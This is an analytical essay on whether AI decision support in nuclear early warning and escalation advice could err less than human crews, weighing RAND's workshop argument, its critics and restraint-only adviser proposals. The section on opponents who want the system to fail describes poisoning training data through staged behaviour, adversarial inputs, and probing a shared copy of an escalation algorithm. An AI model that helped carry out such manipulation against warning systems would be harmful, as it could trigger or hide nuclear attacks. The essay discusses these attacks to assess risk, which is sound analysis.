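# Whether AI decision support in nuclear command and control could become less error-prone than human judgement

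## How a missile warning reaches a decision, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. By some estimates, the American version comprises more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank). Early warning consists of the satellites and radars that watch for missiles and the command centres whose crews judge whether a launch is an attack. Much of this work is already automatic. Computers merge sensor data and raise an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold, and other software lays out response options for commanders.

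AI decision-support software sorts, interprets or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Whether it could come to make fewer mistakes than people make without it depends on which step from warning to decision uses it, because the steps differ in how much time they allow, what evidence they use and whether anyone can check the result afterwards.

### One launch, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, drew up a public timetable of how the United States gets from a missile warning to a launch decision (*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, 2019). The timetable begins when Russia launches a missile, whose warheads reach the United States 27 to 30 minutes later.

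Within about a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust plume, which lasts while the engines burn, for four to seven minutes. The detection goes at once to warning teams at the Pentagon's war room, at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards North American airspace. The Defense Support Program satellites did this job for half a century. The Space Force moved the last two into a graveyard orbit in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), is still operating, and a newer generation is on its way.

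By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as none, medium or high. According to Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, computers can send some notices of short-range launches on their own, but humans must analyse a possible direct threat. The crews get practice with real launches; Ayre (2026), in *Seconds Matter*, describes Space Force operators handling more than 150 missiles fired towards Israel within hours in April 2024, and nearly 200 that October. But those barrages came during an open conflict, and an unexpected signal in peacetime poses a different problem.

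If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. At minute 9 or 10, the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends an option. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. The president hears updates and deliberates until about minute 17, then tells the war room which option to execute. Officers there check the president's identity with a code and send out an order half the length of a tweet. Missile crews authenticate the order, and the silo-based missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27.

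On Blair's schedule, the president has roughly seven minutes between the briefing and the order. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two to three minutes at best, after officers have taken the time needed to establish that the attack is real. In Blair's sequence, the president also starts hearing options before the radar reports arrive. AI could do little about that, since a radar can't detect a missile until it climbs into view. Any time software saves would have to come from interpreting, briefing and conferring.

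Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) do not accept the picture of a conveyor belt. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress by the Institute for Defense Analyses, they stress that a president can always decline to act and keep gathering information. They describe staff moving back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, with nuclear use a possible but not presumed outcome. They recommended keeping the ability to fire promptly, which Blair campaigned against, so neither their timetable nor his comes from a neutral party.

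### Two sensors and two kinds of error

The main technical safeguard in the chain is dual phenomenology, a rule that officers may not treat a signal as a real attack until "two independent information sources using different physical principles" confirm it, in practice infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor but not by a radar. Chambers and colleagues describe two further checks. Before this confirmation, human analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and after it, a conference compares several sources.

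The rule has gaps. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines to escape detection altogether. Under STRATCOM's 2011 warning procedures, which it may since have replaced, the infrared or the radar system counts as "green" once it covers 75 per cent of the threat area, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). A system rated green can therefore leave a quarter of that area without one of the two checks. The rule also depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A fault in something they share, such as the software that merges their data, could make both checks fail.

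Dual phenomenology matters most under launch on warning, a policy or option of retaliating while enemy missiles are still in flight, based on sensor data alone. American officials often call this "launch under attack". The option exists because the United States can see a strike coming towards its silos but cannot move the missiles inside them. Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have kept the option but made it policy not to rely on it, because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. They think the pressure to fire early would be heavy only if an enemy launched a massive strike on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They value the option mainly as a deterrent, since an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles before they launch.

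A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss). According to the STRATCOM procedures, crews can adjust the balance between detection and false alarms but can never eliminate false alarms. The right balance depends on the use. In regional wars, where short-range missiles arrive within minutes, commanders have chosen what they call "assured" warning, which means fast reports but more false ones. For an attack on the United States itself, they want unambiguous reports.

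Requiring a stronger signal before concluding that an attack is under way reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Only better evidence, or better interpretation of the same evidence, can reduce both errors at once. An AI system would have to provide one or the other to count as less error-prone than human judgement.

A president may make the same two errors, ordering a strike based on false or misread information or lacking the confidence to act in time when acting would have helped. Chambers and colleagues think a launch against a nonexistent threat is extremely improbable, partly because officers caught every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. They worry more that leaders in a real war might misread what an adversary's strike had done or was meant to achieve.

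Strategic stability means that rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or start an arms race. Early warning contributes to it when a state is confident enough in its sensors, and in the survival of its forces, to wait. A new warning tool that reduces one state's errors can therefore still harm stability if it makes a rival fear losing its own ability to retaliate.

Like the American system, Russia's is vast and decades old, with a single decision-maker at the top, but its leaders may have much less time. The physicist Theodore Postol (2022) estimated that their radars would give seven to eight minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders have. He also argued that Russia's newest warning satellites still look past the edge of the Earth instead of down at it, and do not provide general surveillance of launches worldwide.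 China's equipment is simpler and newer. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a Pentagon assessment of December 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites now support a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead detonates. China thus has the hardware for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not require it. They admit that no outsider can judge this with high confidence, and their evidence is indirect. Chinese military texts emphasize speed of reaction, and Chinese researchers treat false alarms mostly as an engineering problem. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried chiefly about misses, unlike American military analysts.

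### Where AI could enter

The first step where AI could enter is the filtering of false tracks. Auroras, solar glare and interference can look like a launch to an infrared sensor. An algorithm can compare the speed, altitude and motion of each new track with those of past missiles and mark the tracks that do not fit.

The next step is sensor fusion, which merges infrared, radar and other data into one picture. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed this up, reduce false positives and help tell real warheads from decoys. Fusion is meant to support the rule requiring two separate answers, but it can also weaken it. Richter and Tom point out that a fused result may hide which sensor detected what, and that an officer with only minutes to decide may settle for one high-confidence answer. Designers could keep the check by running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor and treating the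 fused picture as advice only.

Judging intent requires a different kind of evidence. When Russia fired a ballistic missile at Ukraine near the city of Dnipro, American officials did not fear a nuclear attack, partly because they had seen no sign that warheads were being moved, according to the Gulf Times account. An AI system could search intelligence for such signs over days or weeks. Chambers and colleagues say that recognising an adversary's preparations earlier is among the most important improvements the United States could make, because staff could start work on options before a missile is launched. They add that watch cells followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War, and that Washington now gives this less attention.

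AI could also enter at the two later points closest to the president. It could forecast escalation by simulating how an adversary might respond to each move, and it could recommend options during the conference. Saltini and colleagues foresee systems that propose courses of action and contingency plans "within moments", while commanders make the final choice.

Different kinds of AI suit these jobs. Filtering calls for a narrow classifier, a program that labels measurements as, for example, "missile" or "not missile", and learns to do so from an archive of tracks that analysts have since identified. Its developers can count its errors, at least on launches like those in the archive. Forecasting an adversary's next move, or advising a president in words, calls for something closer to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, reason in words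 and play roles in simulations. These tasks have no comparable archive, because historians still argue over what leaders intended in past crises and nobody knows what would have followed had they acted differently.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, similarly distinguished the rule-based programs that nuclear states have used since the Cold War, which do well when inputs are predictable, from LLMs, which she considered too opaque and too likely to state falsehoods confidently for this role. She called for a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, but greater capability does not provide correct answers against which to check a model's judgement of whether a rival is bluffing.

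Evidence about one kind of system therefore does not carry over to the other. A filter's score on archived tracks does not show how well an LLM would judge a foreign leader's intentions. Nor does an LLM's escalation in a war game give grounds for distrusting a filter. Fusion falls between the two. Combining only radar and infrared data is close to classification, but adding intelligence reports starts to involve judgements of intent.

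### What is under development

The best-documented narrow classifier in this field is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, which the contractor Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. According to a Space Force announcement, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply five or six real launches a month. A proof of concept on more than 100,000 tracks showed that the software could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, crews would still face about 1,300 false tracks a month, or 240 for each real launch.

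The perfect record on real launches deserves some caution because the Space Force did not say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as the monthly traffic, it held only about 80 real launches, though the developers may well have included more. A system with a true miss rate of 3 or 4 per cent could still detect 80 in a row. A false track is also only a spurious entry on an operator's screen, not a false alarm of nuclear attack, and crews already dismiss thousands of them. Removing most of them lightens the workload but does not necessarily stop the rare error that reaches a commander.

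Accounts also differ on what operators would see. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that reach them. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. If the software mislabels a real missile, the operator can catch the error only if the track is still displayed.

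It is unclear whether the software ever went into service. The Space Force expected to accept it by March 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would begin that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that it did. The company's *Ground Systems* page describes a "concept" and gives the reduction in false tracks as 70 per cent, not 80.

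Machine learning has probably entered American missile warning by another route, through software that processes satellite data. A Space Force warning squadron accepted new software of this kind on 23 September 2025, as part of a programme called FORGE. Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a dramatic gain in sensitivity. Space Operations Command promised accuracy and speed in its announcement but did not mention AI, so the claim that the software uses machine learning rests on the vendor's word. Greater sensitivity also has a drawback. Stengel argued for a filter on the grounds that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

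A more ambitious project is at the solicitation stage. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to respond to its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation by 24 September 2026. DIU wants AI that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software must attach confidence scores to its alerts and record the sources of its data. Those records would help an officer check whether two independent sensors agreed. The software must also support workflows ranging from analyst review of each alert to full automation.

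Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treated the project as missile defence, and the solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons. But missile defence and nuclear warning are closely linked. Hayes shows that the same infrared satellites and control station have served both regional and strategic warning.

Analysts can only infer how far AI has been integrated into the nuclear system itself. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM in 2025, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 but insisted that humans would keep the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues conclude from this, and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear laboratories, that integration is very likely under way. The laboratory work is weak support, because its stated purposes are research and risk evaluation. Even less is public about Russia. The Chinese papers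 that Richter and Tom collected include a design for a system to recognise ballistic missiles, written by authors linked to a military test complex in Xinjiang, but these papers are research and do not show that China has fielded such a system.

In the most recent outside assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on some, such as NC3 cybersecurity. The department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office tasks. Tools for those purposes may still inform a nuclear decision, because most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions.

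## The argument that fallible AI could be stabilising in the long run

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) is mostly about danger, but one paragraph discusses the idea that AI decision support might one day make nuclear decisions safer. Geist and Lohn reported on three workshops that their employer, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in May and June 2017 to examine whether AI would stabilise or destabilise relations between nuclear powers by 2040.

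The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They imagined futures such as a resurgent Russia or a collapsing North Korea that attacks its neighbours. The second, in San Francisco, had 19, including prominent AI researchers. They disagreed about whether AI should advise leaders in a crisis. Some wanted only humans to do this work, while others thought that unrealistic. At the third, in Arlington, Virginia, 15 participants discussed what governments should do. They included officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. The workshops produced opinions rather than measurements, and they predate today's large language models.

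Geist and Lohn considered an AI adviser on escalation and based their forecast on progress in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go, and its developers were moving on to StarCraft, a computer war game that involves logistics and infrastructure. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of military war games better than any person, and that commanders would then rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. They worried that this trust might be unjustified because nuclear war is so different from routine decisions.

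Under the heading "The Periods Beyond High Fallibility", Geist and Lohn report that workshop participants agreed the danger would peak just after AI makes something new possible, such as advice on escalation. They call this the break-in period, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. If the technology matures in peacetime, its developers can keep improving it past the point at which a military could first have fielded it, and users can learn its limits. Eventually the system's capabilities, "while fallible, would be less error-prone than their human alternatives", and therefore stabilising in the long term. It is unclear whether this conclusion was the workshops' view or only Geist and Lohn's. Participants as a whole thought that AI could well upset nuclear stability by 2040.

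### The five premises

Written out as premises, the claim runs as follows:

1. People make mistakes when they judge warnings and decide about escalation.
2. An AI system's errors become rarer with time, technical progress and testing.
3. At some point the AI system's error rate falls below the human one.
4. The world survives the transition, preferably because the system matures in peacetime.
5. Fewer errors mean more stability.

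Geist and Lohn take it for granted that people err. The one false alarm they mention, in the Soviet Union in 1983, began with a malfunction in the warning system, so it is an example of machine error. They usefully point out that neither AI systems nor people have real examples to learn from, because nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange. People, too, learn from exercises and simulations.

They mostly defend the premise that AI errors will become rarer, arguing that progress had been steady and that heavy investment by companies and governments made it likely to continue. They also allow that a system could become safer while making the same mistakes, if its users come to understand when it makes them. However, Geist and Lohn expected opponents to be able to tamper with training data, or manipulate a finished system's inputs, for a long time to come. Opponents who keep learning can use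 such attacks to push the error rate back up. Testers would have to imagine every such attack in advance, which Geist and Lohn call an "impossibly tall order", though every military system faces the same problem.

They give no argument that the AI error rate will fall below the human one. It could level off before then, and a few participants did expect progress to stall once current techniques matured. False alarms and missed attacks also need to be compared separately, since a system might raise fewer false alarms than a human crew but miss more attacks. And because an AI adviser leaves the decision to a person, the relevant comparison is between officers who have the system and officers who do not.

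Geist and Lohn argue that error rates will fall and that the transition would be safe under certain conditions, but they assume that fewer errors would mean more stability, linking the two only with the word "therefore". Elsewhere in the paper, they describe ways a more capable system could make war more likely, for instance by helping one side find the other's missiles.

### The break-in period

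A safe transition requires peace, because an error is less dangerous in calm times, when a surprise attack looks implausible. But no military can choose when its next crisis comes, and a half-finished tool that promises speed would look most attractive during a crisis.

Geist and Lohn give no figures for how bad the break-in period might be or how long it would last, and the argument depends on both. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system triples the yearly risk of accidental war for five years and then permanently halves it. The first five years would add a total of ten times the original yearly risk, and each later year would remove half of the original yearly risk, so offsetting the added risk would take 20 years. If the break-in period lasted one year, it would take four.

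Software rarely stays unchanged for 20 years. If risk is highest after a military introduces a new capability, as the workshop participants believed, then a military that keeps adding capabilities will keep returning to that period of high risk. The long-run gain in stability might never come, or might come only from narrow tools that engineers leave unchanged, such as a filter for false tracks.

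In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has since given a fuller account of the transition. He divides it into three stages according to how closely people's trust matches a system's real performance. In the first stage, people overrate the system, which leads to automation bias, where they rely on its output, or the absence of any, instead of checking for themselves. In the second, the trust gap, they underrate the system, perhaps after an accident, although it has kept improving. In the third, they have enough experience to trust it about as much as its performance warrants.

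In this model, the danger persists after the machine becomes more accurate than people, because an officer in the trust gap might ignore a system that correctly identifies a warning as false. Horowitz compares this to the Union generals in the American Civil War who kept muzzle-loading guns when better rifles were available. He adds that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile detection, as a hedge against automation bias. He thinks the riskiest case is when enthusiasm leads a military to deploy algorithms that still have serious reliability problems. Faster technical progress could shorten the period in which this might happen, and slow progress might keep the systems out of service.

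Horowitz calls the model notional and says that the evidence needed to test it against nuclear systems doesn't exist yet. Some products, such as DVD players, never went through the cycle of hype and disappointment it describes. The model is still more useful than a single falling curve, because it treats human trust as something that can fail separately from the machine. He recommends training operators in the limits of their algorithms, which a military can do before the technology is perfect.

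### Reliable warning and radical transparency

Geist and Lohn support the long-term claim with two further ideas. The first is that AI could ease a tension within deterrence. To deter a first strike, a state must convince its rival that it will retaliate whatever happens, which encourages governments to prepare to launch under attack. But the readier a state is to launch on a warning, the more harm a false warning can do, especially in a crisis. AI could make early warning more reliable, so that a state could keep the threat of retaliation with less risk of acting on a false alarm.

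They immediately question this, because an aggressor who believes that it can predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would otherwise have discouraged. They also describe a more hopeful sequence, in which better intelligence makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, allies need less reassurance, and the United States can shrink its arsenal, which reassures its rivals. For this to work, every state would need equally good intelligence, rivals' intentions would have to be "genuinely benign", and officials' confidence in the system would have to be well justified. The last condition assumes that the AI system has become reliable enough, which is unproved.

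The other idea, which Geist and Lohn call radical transparency, is for a state to give its rival a copy of the algorithm that advises it on escalation. The rival could then see which actions would lead the algorithm to recommend a strong response, and would be less likely to provoke one by accident. Geist and Lohn thought this might make miscalculation "nearly impossible", but they labelled it a highly optimistic possibility. The rival might use its copy to stay just below the threshold for a strong response, or to work out how to fool the algorithm.

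They reply that a state should assume its rival will get the algorithm anyway, and should build one that stays secure even then. This is an old principle in cryptography, but it applies poorly here. A good cipher stays safe after its design becomes public because the key remains secret, and an AI adviser has no obvious equivalent of a key. A rival with a working copy could try millions of combinations of troop movements and public statements until it found one that the adviser rated as harmless. The rival also could not learn from the copy what secret intelligence the real system was receiving, or whether the president would follow its advice. Sharing the algorithm could still clear up some misunderstandings about doctrine, but "nearly impossible" is much too strong.

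### Later supporters

People who see a benefit here appear to be a minority. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used the chatbot Perplexity to search for works published since 2022 and found that most were negative about AI in nuclear weapons systems. This is a rough measure, and he left out writing by the American military, where he might have found more enthusiasm.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the fullest of the early sympathetic treatments, argued that automation, "used properly", could reduce accidents and false alarms and give leaders more time in a crisis. Some of that time would come from sorting sensor data faster, and some from getting orders to the forces more quickly, so that leaders could spend more of the available minutes thinking. The paper admitted that a shorter launch procedure also has fewer points at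 which someone can stop a mistake.

They were thinking mostly of older, rule-based software. They thought machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control, and that even as an adviser, a learning system could at best report that something was out of the ordinary. No one has ever launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack, so there are no data on what the preparations look like, and a state getting ready to strike first may look much like one getting ready to retaliate.

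Horowitz and colleagues concluded that decision-support systems are "not inherently destabilizing", but their historical example went badly. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to assess when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what the leaders already feared, and its assessments then strengthened those fears. Software with fewer errors would not have helped, because the problem was in the reports. Horowitz and colleagues also did not predict that machines would outperform people. They held that the outcome depends on design, training and the culture of the organisation that uses the system.

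In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) judged AI decision support to be relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. They thought AI would probably be stabilising in today's early-warning systems too, "if the risks are managed", but were warier of combining it with large new sensor networks that might expose a rival's mobile missiles. They also wrote that there were not yet AI systems transparent enough for early warning, or protocols for testing them.

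Other supporters attach similar conditions. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gives leaders more time to decide. Scharre and Depp argued in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient "if properly implemented". The argument depends mostly on these conditions. A properly implemented system is, almost by definition, one that helps, and the open question is whether a military could tell that its system was properly implemented.

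Cox and Williams called AI *The Unavoidable Technology* in the title of their 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, and asserted in the subtitle that it can strengthen nuclear stability. Hruby and Miller also called the use of AI in nuclear-weapon systems apparently inevitable. If its use is inevitable, governments have good reason to prepare for the break-in period, but inevitability would not be evidence that AI will eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

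More recent supporters would use AI to study how nuclear crises might unfold, rather than at the moment of decision. Keay (2026), in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes giving a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. The model would then run a scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to map the ways a crisis could escalate or stop, not to predict what will happen. Keay argues that refusing to use AI like this would carry its own risk, because planners would have to rely on a handful of past crises and small war games. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also favours using AI to understand how crises escalate but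 opposes any reduction of human involvement in launch decisions.

This claim is more modest than Geist and Lohn's and easier to defend. Analysts have months to look for errors, and the model only has to suggest possibilities that people would have missed, not beat human judgement. Checking the model is still difficult. Keay reports that his simulations and his exercises with human players produced similar results about when leaders might first use nuclear weapons. But he used lessons from human exercises to set up the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two methods were independent.

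### An adviser that can only counsel restraint

The claim can also be made more modest by limiting what the AI system may report during a warning. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, took up RAND's idea of a trusted adviser and proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that an apparent attack is not happening. He reasoned that AI would add little speed, because existing systems already process data quickly, and that officers instead need help doubting an alarming signal. In past false alarms, he argued, that doubt came from individuals who went against the data or the protocol on a gut feeling. He would train the algorithm on those alarms and have it examine a new one from several angles, not only the technical one.

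Such an adviser can produce reasons for doubt or say nothing, which gives four possible results.

| The warning is | The adviser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False | finds reasons for doubt | Officers have help in rejecting the warning |
| False | finds none | Officers are no worse off, unless they take silence as confirmation |
| Real | finds none | The response goes ahead as it would have done |
| Real | wrongly finds reasons for doubt | The response comes late, or only after the first warheads land |

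An ordinary adviser could start a nuclear war by telling a president that a false warning is real. The worst that a restraint-only adviser can do directly is delay retaliation for a real attack. The United States could then lose the missiles in its silos and perhaps its president, but its submarines at sea would still be able to respond. Because a restraint-only adviser's errors would do much less harm than an ordinary adviser's mistake could, it could be useful without being very accurate.

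This advantage depends on how officers interpret the adviser's silence. If the system has correctly explained away dozens of odd signals and then flags no problem with a warning, officers would naturally take that as a sign that the attack is real. They would then be using it as an ordinary adviser, whatever its designers intended.

The system would also have little training data, because serious false alarms are rare. It would be best at recognising causes that are already known, and a new fault might look nothing like the old ones. To avoid classifying every warning as false, it would need examples of what an attack looks like, which would have to come from missile tests and simulations.

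But the proposal gives up some protection against missed attacks. The adviser can't report an attack that the sensors have failed to detect, and it may lead officers to dismiss one that they did detect. Geist and Lohn imagined an attacker who discovers a pattern of launches that an AI system will classify as safe while the missiles are on their way. An adviser built to find innocent explanations is an obvious target for that trick. If a rival thought the trick would work, launch on warning would also be a weaker deterrent.

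In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) propose reducing the danger of a false warning without relying on an adviser. They see machine learning as part of the problem. They imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report a missile warning and cannot see the raw data because new software has made it inaccessible. They also point out that a system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

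As a remedy, Falcone and colleagues propose a policy called "decide under attack", which they take from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the president died or lost contact with the forces, the forces could still carry it out. The delay is meant to guard against both a failure to retaliate for a real attack and an irretrievable strike in response to a false warning. According to Hruby and Miller, Winnefeld's version would hold back the response until several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed.

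If the attack is real, the delay means some missiles will be destroyed before they can be fired, although Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive. The delay also creates a new risk. An enemy or a terrorist group might fake an attack convincingly enough to obtain a conditional order from the president, then cut communications so that the president could not withdraw it. Falcone and colleagues answer that, with no real attack under way, other channels would still be working. Winnefeld's requirement offers firmer protection, since several nuclear explosions are much harder to fake than a track on a screen.

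Under such a policy, the accuracy of the first warning matters far less, and so does whether an AI system or a human crew judges it better. But a state can wait only if it expects its forces to survive. Horowitz and colleagues expect states without that confidence to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

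## The arguments that AI would not make nuclear command safer

People doubt that AI advisers will make nuclear command safer for different, often conflicting reasons. Geist and Lohn sorted the experts at their workshops into three camps. "Complacents" thought that nuclear crises were too complex, and data on them too scarce, for even advanced AI to change much. "Alarmists" feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance even if it barely worked, and some opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary could trick a system, however capable it was.

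The camps' names describe how worried people were, which is a poor guide to what their arguments imply. Complacents were calm because they expected AI to make little difference. If they are right, an AI adviser will remain worse than a human one for a long time, and a government that deploys one anyway will remain in the break-in period. Geist and Lohn suspected that their workshops underrepresented this camp, because the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most.

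### A task with no data and no boundaries

Complacents tended to see interpreting a nuclear crisis as "AI-complete", meaning that the relevant information is so varied that a computer could outperform people at it only if it could outperform them generally. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, such as a troop movement, a leader's state of mind or a mistranslated speech. If they are right, progress at Go or at sorting satellite tracks gives little reason to believe that an AI adviser will err less often than a human.

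Even if this argument is right, AI could still become less error-prone than human judgement, only later. Complacents thought superintelligence unlikely but expected that it would probably be safer than people if it arrived. AI has become far more general since 2017, which weakens any objection based only on the breadth of the task.

The lack of any nuclear war to learn from is harder to overcome. At a debate in Washington in January 2025, Paul Scharre, who had co-written two of the cautiously favourable papers on AI and nuclear stability, argued against using AI even to speed up the analysis of a possible strike. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he called AI systems "terrible at adapting to novelty" and said they should be expected to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. Some self-driving cars have driven into parked fire engines despite having abundant road data to learn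 from.

Scharre was especially worried about a failure that stays hidden until a crisis. A warning system might predict events correctly throughout peacetime, then fail in conditions unlike anything in its data. By then, officers would have stopped checking it because of its good record.

An AI warning system could make fewer errors than a human crew overall but more in a crisis, when an error could start a war. In an invented example, the system and the crew each make one judgement a day for 10,000 days, ten of which fall in a crisis. The system errs in one in 10,000 ordinary judgements and half of crisis judgements. The crew errs in one in 100 ordinary judgements and one in ten crisis judgements. Over the whole period, the system makes about six errors and the crew about 101, but on the ten crisis days the system makes five and the crew makes one.

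People lack this experience too, as Geist and Lohn noted, but Scharre argued that people adapt to new conditions and AI cannot. That claim is now too sweeping, because general-purpose models handle unfamiliar problems much better than they did in January 2025. Scharre also assumed that people adapt well when they have only minutes to decide.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued the other side, had a better reply. She wanted AI to recognise patterns, classify objects and work out flight paths, leaving leaders more time for the decision itself. Developers have records of real launches for those jobs, so the objection applies mainly to advice about escalation. Even Lohn and Geist, who originated the stabilising argument, accepted part of the objection. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), an article introducing their RAND paper, they wrote that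 machines might prove less error-prone than people in many contexts, but that the moment when this would be true of navigating conflicts was "still far off in the future".

Scharre also said that nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures". No human crew meets that standard, so taken literally it would rule out the present system as well as any AI version. It makes more sense as a demand for a very low error rate.

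### An opponent who wants the system to fail

At least one capable enemy would want an AI system that advises nuclear commanders to fail, whereas most people around navigation and scheduling software want it to work. Critics who worry about subversion therefore doubt that the system's errors will become rarer as the technology improves, since the enemy's methods will improve too.

Geist and Lohn describe several ways to attack an AI adviser. An intruder could hack the computers and alter data at the input, at the output or on its way to the display. An opponent could also corrupt the training data without breaking into anything, by behaving misleadingly for years. For instance, it could move its missile launchers every spring until the software learned to treat the movement as routine. Manipulating a finished system's inputs can be just as subtle. Researchers have fooled image classifiers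 with changes too small for a person to see. An opponent might similarly fool an AI adviser by mobilising forces in a certain pattern or releasing statements in a certain order.

One group at RAND's second workshop thought this weakness was intrinsic to most machine-learning techniques. The group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that fool another. Nine years later, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) still listed vulnerability to such manipulation among the technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

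Deliberate attacks can also make an error rate a poor guide to risk in a crisis. Random errors will rarely coincide with a crisis, but an opponent can time an attack to cause an error during one. A system that errs once in a million ordinary cases may err every time it receives an input that an opponent has prepared.

An opponent's motives somewhat limit the danger from deception. Few states would gain from convincing a nuclear-armed rival that missiles were on their way, whereas an attacker would want to hide a real strike. Deception should therefore cause more missed attacks than false alarms, unless a third party wants to start a war between two enemies. But a state that wrongly believed it could hide an attack from a rival's warning system might still risk a first strike, and the rival would struggle to disprove this belief without revealing how its system worked.

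The ability to fool AI could also have a calming effect. A state that fears an AI-guided search for its mobile missiles may feel safer if it knows how to deceive the software.

Supporters can fairly insist on comparing AI with people, who can also be deceived. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects adversaries to use fake recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort the warning signs that governments watch. Such fakes could also mislead an analyst who used no AI.

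### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Even an accurate and well-defended adviser would be only one part of a larger system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade.

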